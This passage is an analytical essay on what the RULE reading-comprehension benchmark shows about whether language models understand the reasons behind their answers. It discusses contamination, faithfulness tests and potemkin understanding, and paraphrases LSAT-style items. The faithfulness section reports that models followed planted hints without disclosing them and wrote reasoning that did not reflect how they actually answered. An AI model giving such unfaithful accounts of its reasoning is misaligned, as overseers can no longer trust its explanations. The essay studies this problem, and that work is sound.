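The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Kawabata and Sugawara draw a milder conclusion from RULE, that models can choose the correct option without fully understanding why the others are wrong.

Even people do not always identify the reasons behind their correct answers. When the majority of workers answered a RULE main question correctly, the majority also got all of its subquestions right only 57.8% of the time; the figure for InstructGPT was 25.1%. People probably sometimes reason well and still get a subquestion wrong; otherwise, they would have answered 42% of those main questions without reasoning. The argument should therefore assume only that reasoners can usually identify their reasons. It can then support a conclusion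 about a model's answers in general, but not about any single answer.

### Proving one option right

If exactly one option is correct, a reader who proves it correct also knows that the others are wrong, but not necessarily why. Kawabata and Sugawara used a ReClor question about teachers as a solved example. The premises in its passage are that teachers should do nothing to lose their students' respect, and that students can sense when someone is hiding ignorance. The conclusion is that a teacher who doesn't know an answer should not pretend to know it. The task is to find the assumption that makes this conclusion follow.

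The correct option is that a teacher loses students' respect every time the students notice an attempt to cover up ignorance. Under this assumption, pretending would make a teacher lose respect, so the conclusion follows. A reader who has checked this can choose the option without ever considering why one of the distractors, that students respect honesty above all else, is not enough.

A model can therefore fail an eliminative subquestion even if its reasoning about the main question is sound. The failure still shows a weakness in how the model understands the distractor, because a good reader should be able to work out why that option is wrong when asked.

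One reply is that many ReClor questions require the reader to compare options. According to the passage of another ReClor question, people expect country life to be healthier and more relaxing than city life, but surveys find as much illness and stress in the country as in the city. The reader has to choose the option these statements support most, which requires considering how much support each option has. The correct option is that country life is neither healthier nor more relaxing, and one distractor is that a natural rhythm of life is unhealthy.

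This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. The correct option nearly restates the survey results, so a reader can see that it has more support than the others without working out exactly where each of them fails.

RULE's results show slight signs of this difference. InstructGPT did somewhat worse on subquestions about sufficient assumptions, the type in the teacher example, and somewhat better on those about strengthening or weakening an argument, where comparison matters more. Kawabata and Sugawara do not consider these differences significant.

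### Other good reasons and faulty items

A model can also fail a subquestion because it has a different good reason. An example from RULE's instructions to writers shows how easily this can happen. Alicia and Peter each took a neighbor's car without permission. The police only warned Alicia but charged Peter with theft after a speeding taxi hit the car he was driving. The author argues that Alicia should have been charged too. He admits that only the car Peter took was damaged, but points out that the taxi was at fault.

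The question is what role the statement about the damage plays in the argument. The correct option is that it shows awareness of a fact on which someone might base an objection. One distractor is that it justifies the difference in how the police treated the two drivers. These are the instructions' recommended rationales, in paraphrase:

- **For the correct option:** The author raises the damage as a possible objection and denies that it accounts for the difference.
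- **Against the distractor:** The damage does not justify the difference, because it was only how Peter's theft came to light.

The rationale for the correct option is also a good reason to reject the distractor, because an author who denies that the damage matters is not using it to justify anything. If this rationale were an option in an eliminative subquestion, a model could choose it for a sound reason and still be marked wrong. Researchers could find out how common this is by having experts review the cases where a model chose the selective rationale for an eliminative subquestion.

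A model may also fail a subquestion because the item is flawed, since some of RULE's rationales are poor and some of its subquestions are unclear. A simple precaution is to count only the subquestions that a separate group of people answered correctly. In RULE, the human majority answered 82.6% of the 3,003 subquestions correctly, which would leave about 2,480. A model's failures on these would be harder to attribute to flawed items, though some subquestions could still have a second good answer that people did not choose.

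### Memorized answers

Memorization could also produce a gap, since the main questions and their answers were public years before the subquestions. A model that had memorized the answers could do well on the main questions even if it could not reason.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training data can spoil a test. In dataset contamination, the data contains the test questions or close copies, so the model can recall the answers. In task contamination, the data contains a benchmark's training examples, which are similar to the test questions. A model that has seen 10,000 school math problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, whereas a model that has seen only three may have to reason.

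Either kind could affect RULE. A model trained on ReClor's training set has seen the main questions. A model that hasn't seen those exact questions has probably still seen many other LSAT questions, but few questions like RULE's subquestions. Nwadike and colleagues use some ReClor questions as examples of items that a model can answer through learned associations, and others as examples of items that require a search through several steps.

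InstructGPT scored much lower on the main questions without the passage, so it was not just recalling answers from the questions and options. But the passage may have helped it recall them.

The best test for memorization is to write subquestions for an exam released after the model's training data ended, as Ku did with main questions from the April 2025 LSAT. If the gap is as large on the new exam as on older exams of similar difficulty, memorized answers are probably not the cause. A new exam does not rule out task contamination, because it has the same format as the older ones.

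A designer can also change a question so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues that similarly replaced a fixed set of math problems with many controlled variants. In one ReClor question, Miguel's graduation is normally held in a stadium with no limit on guests, but if it rains, the ceremony moves to a gymnasium and each graduate gets three tickets. Four of Miguel's relatives want to attend, and the conclusion is that probably only three will be able to. The option that best supports this conclusion is that rain is very likely.

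The designer could swap the rules so that the stadium has the three-ticket limit and the gymnasium has none, and replace one distractor with a forecast of dry weather. Dry weather would then be the correct answer, but a model that relied on memory would still choose rain.

ReClor offers another way to check whether a model has seen the original exams, because Yu and colleagues removed one of the five original options from each question. A tester can ask the model to supply the missing option. If it reproduces these options word for word on many questions, it has seen the exams. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since a text may influence a model's answers even when the model can't reproduce it.

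Memorization can also hide a gap. RULE has been freely available online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on its subquestions as well as the main questions. A model that had memorized the answers to both would show no gap, even if it didn't understand the rationales.

### Whether the model used the reason

A model that identifies the right reason may not have used it to answer the main question. It could have relied on a cue in the options instead. The model should get the two questions in separate conversations, so a right answer to the subquestion shows only that it can find the reason when asked. A model may also use information that it can't produce when asked directly, and Meng and colleagues found signs of this.

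Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer is valid and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. Valid reasoning shows that a model can produce a good argument, but faithfulness is much harder to establish.

A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor favors an answer that the model did not choose without the hint. The test covers the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer. In earlier studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

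Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still be faithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. For example, the hint might lead a model to take an option more seriously and find a real argument for it. The written argument would then partly cause the answer.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). One sign is that a model contradicts itself on two versions of a question. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model answers "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The reasoning may look plausible each time, but a tendency to answer "yes" would explain both answers better. Models trained to reason before answering did better on such tests, though not perfectly.

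*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so a result depends partly on the method. Developers' own reports do not resolve this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found in November 2026 that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews. One way to check whether the model needs it is to ask for an answer with no reasoning and see whether the answer stays the same. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) calls this early answering. On logical reading questions, the answer often would stay the same. GPT-5 did nearly as well on the older LSATs with its reasoning turned off,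 so it did not need to write out its reasoning for most questions. It could still have considered the reasons internally.

*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. This would work well with RULE. In the Trisha and Jerod question, the reason for choosing "adequate as it is" is that Trisha thinks families used to be better and Jerod thinks they are good now. A designer could rewrite Jerod's speech so that he also finds today's families inadequate but proposes a different remedy. The new speech could keep the words "good enough", perhaps as something he says people used to believe.

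If a model still chose "adequate as it is" after the rewording, it was probably not relying on that reason. A different answer would be weaker evidence that the model was relying on it, because the new wording could also change the cues.

### What it takes to understand why

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding, which usually involves seeing how things are connected, with knowledge, which can consist of isolated facts. For example, a person can know that it is raining without knowing why.

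The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more specific account, which Morita (2024) quotes in full in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. Hills holds that if q is the reason p is true, someone who understands why p is true believes both p and that q is the reason, and has six abilities. The table applies these abilities to the Trisha and Jerod question, where p is that "adequate as it is" is correct and q is the contrast between the speakers' views. The similar case (p* and q*) could be a dispute about schools.

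| Ability | Do RULE's subquestions test it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Partly, because the model has to follow the rationales to compare them |
| Explain why p in your own words | No |
| Conclude p from q | No, because the subquestion already states p |
| Conclude p* from q* in a similar case | No |
| Given p, give the explanation q | Partly, because the model chooses q from a list |
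| Given p*, give the explanation q* in a similar case | No, because the passages do not come in similar pairs |

The subquestions therefore test parts of two of the six abilities. The main question comes closer to testing whether a model can conclude p from q, but the model must first find q in the passage. A fuller test would include written explanations and pairs of passages with similar arguments.

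Hills's account also limits what we can infer from failures on eliminative subquestions, because it defines understanding for one fact at a time. A model might understand why "adequate as it is" is correct without understanding why "no longer traditional" is incorrect.

Morita gives an example of someone who knows a reason without understanding it. Alice reads in a reliable textbook that ammonia is polar because its molecule is shaped like a pyramid. Polar means that one side of the molecule is more negative than the other. She now knows the cause, but if she learns that a water molecule is bent, she may be unable to conclude that water is polar too. Similarly, a model that had memorized an official LSAT explanation could pass the subquestion but fail on a similar passage.

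Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities go beyond ordinary knowledge. Some argue that knowledge requires the same kind of ability, such as judging whether a source is reliable. Morita replies that Alice needed that ability to learn the fact about ammonia, but that it does not help her draw the conclusion about water.

Morita judges understanding by which abilities a person has gained, not by how the understanding came about. On this view, a model could choose its answer from a cue and still understand the reason. So even if the argument at the start of this section succeeded, it would show how the model reached its answer, not whether it understood.

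### Whether tests for people work for models

The argument also assumes that a question that tests understanding in people tests it in models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could be false. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get haikus wrong the same way every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

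In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of examples such that any f in F_h that matches f* on all of them is f* itself. A person who labels every example in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept.

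Models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. Tests for people also work for models if F_l equals F_h, or if every misunderstanding a model can have is one that people can have too. Otherwise, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

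"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It treats a correct definition as an answer that would indicate understanding in a person. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they then got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, and failed about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fit it, and then recognized that its own lines did not rhyme.

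These models are old now, and the paper uses examples of mistakes rather than human scores to address the concern that the tasks were simply hard. RULE shows why human scores matter. If a main question perfectly tested understanding of its passage, people who got it right would also get nearly all of its subquestions right, but they often did not.

More questions may not solve the problem. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications before counting the keystone as passed, models did only modestly better on ten further questions. Subquestions are extra questions of the same sort, and Kawabata and Sugawara checked them with people, so we know that they work for people but not whether they work for models.

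Failures can be misleading for the same reason. A person who misses a subquestion whose answer is "None of the above choices" probably thought one of the reasons was good enough. InstructGPT missed such subquestions more often when its prompt had no example with that answer, so some of its failures may have been unrelated to the reasons.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on language tests, concludes that high scores can mask deeper failures to generalize. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven". A gap on RULE would fit that description, with a model understanding some reasons and not others.

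### A gap as a warning

A gap can be useful even if its cause is unknown. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 questions that each require several facts. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question both directly and through a checked series of subquestions.

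The subquestions helped smaller models but barely improved the accuracy of the strongest ones, including GPT-5.1. Still, the strongest models' direct answers often differed from the answers they reached through subquestions, and on the hardest set the two agreed at most 59.7% of the time. When they differed, the direct answer was much more likely to be wrong. Having a model reply "I don't know" in these cases identified errors better than standard uncertainty measures did.

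InstructGPT's results give little reason to expect that subquestions about rationales would provide a similar warning, because its subquestion accuracy was about the same whether its main answer was right or wrong.

### Reading the four combinations

The argument relies on cases where a model gets the main question right and a subquestion wrong. Such a case is more serious if the subquestion is selective, because a model that has worked out why an option is correct should be able to recognize that reason. The table lists the main ways to interpret each combination of right and wrong answers to one main question and one of its subquestions.

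| Main question | Subquestion | Possible readings | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model used this reason; it knows the reason but answered from memory or a cue; it matched the wording of the subquestion | Edit the passage so that the reason no longer holds; remove the passage |
| Right | Wrong | The model answered from memory or a cue; it reasoned soundly without needing this reason; it had another good reason; the subquestion is faulty | Use a new exam; ask the model to write its own reason; have people review the subquestion |
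| Wrong | Right | The model understands this option but misjudged another; it learned from the subquestion whether the option was correct; it made a slip on the main question; it matched the wording | Ask the main question several times; ask for the verdict and the reason together |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misunderstood the passage; it guessed both times; it has a defensible reading that the answer key does not allow | Ask what the passage argues; have experts review both answers |
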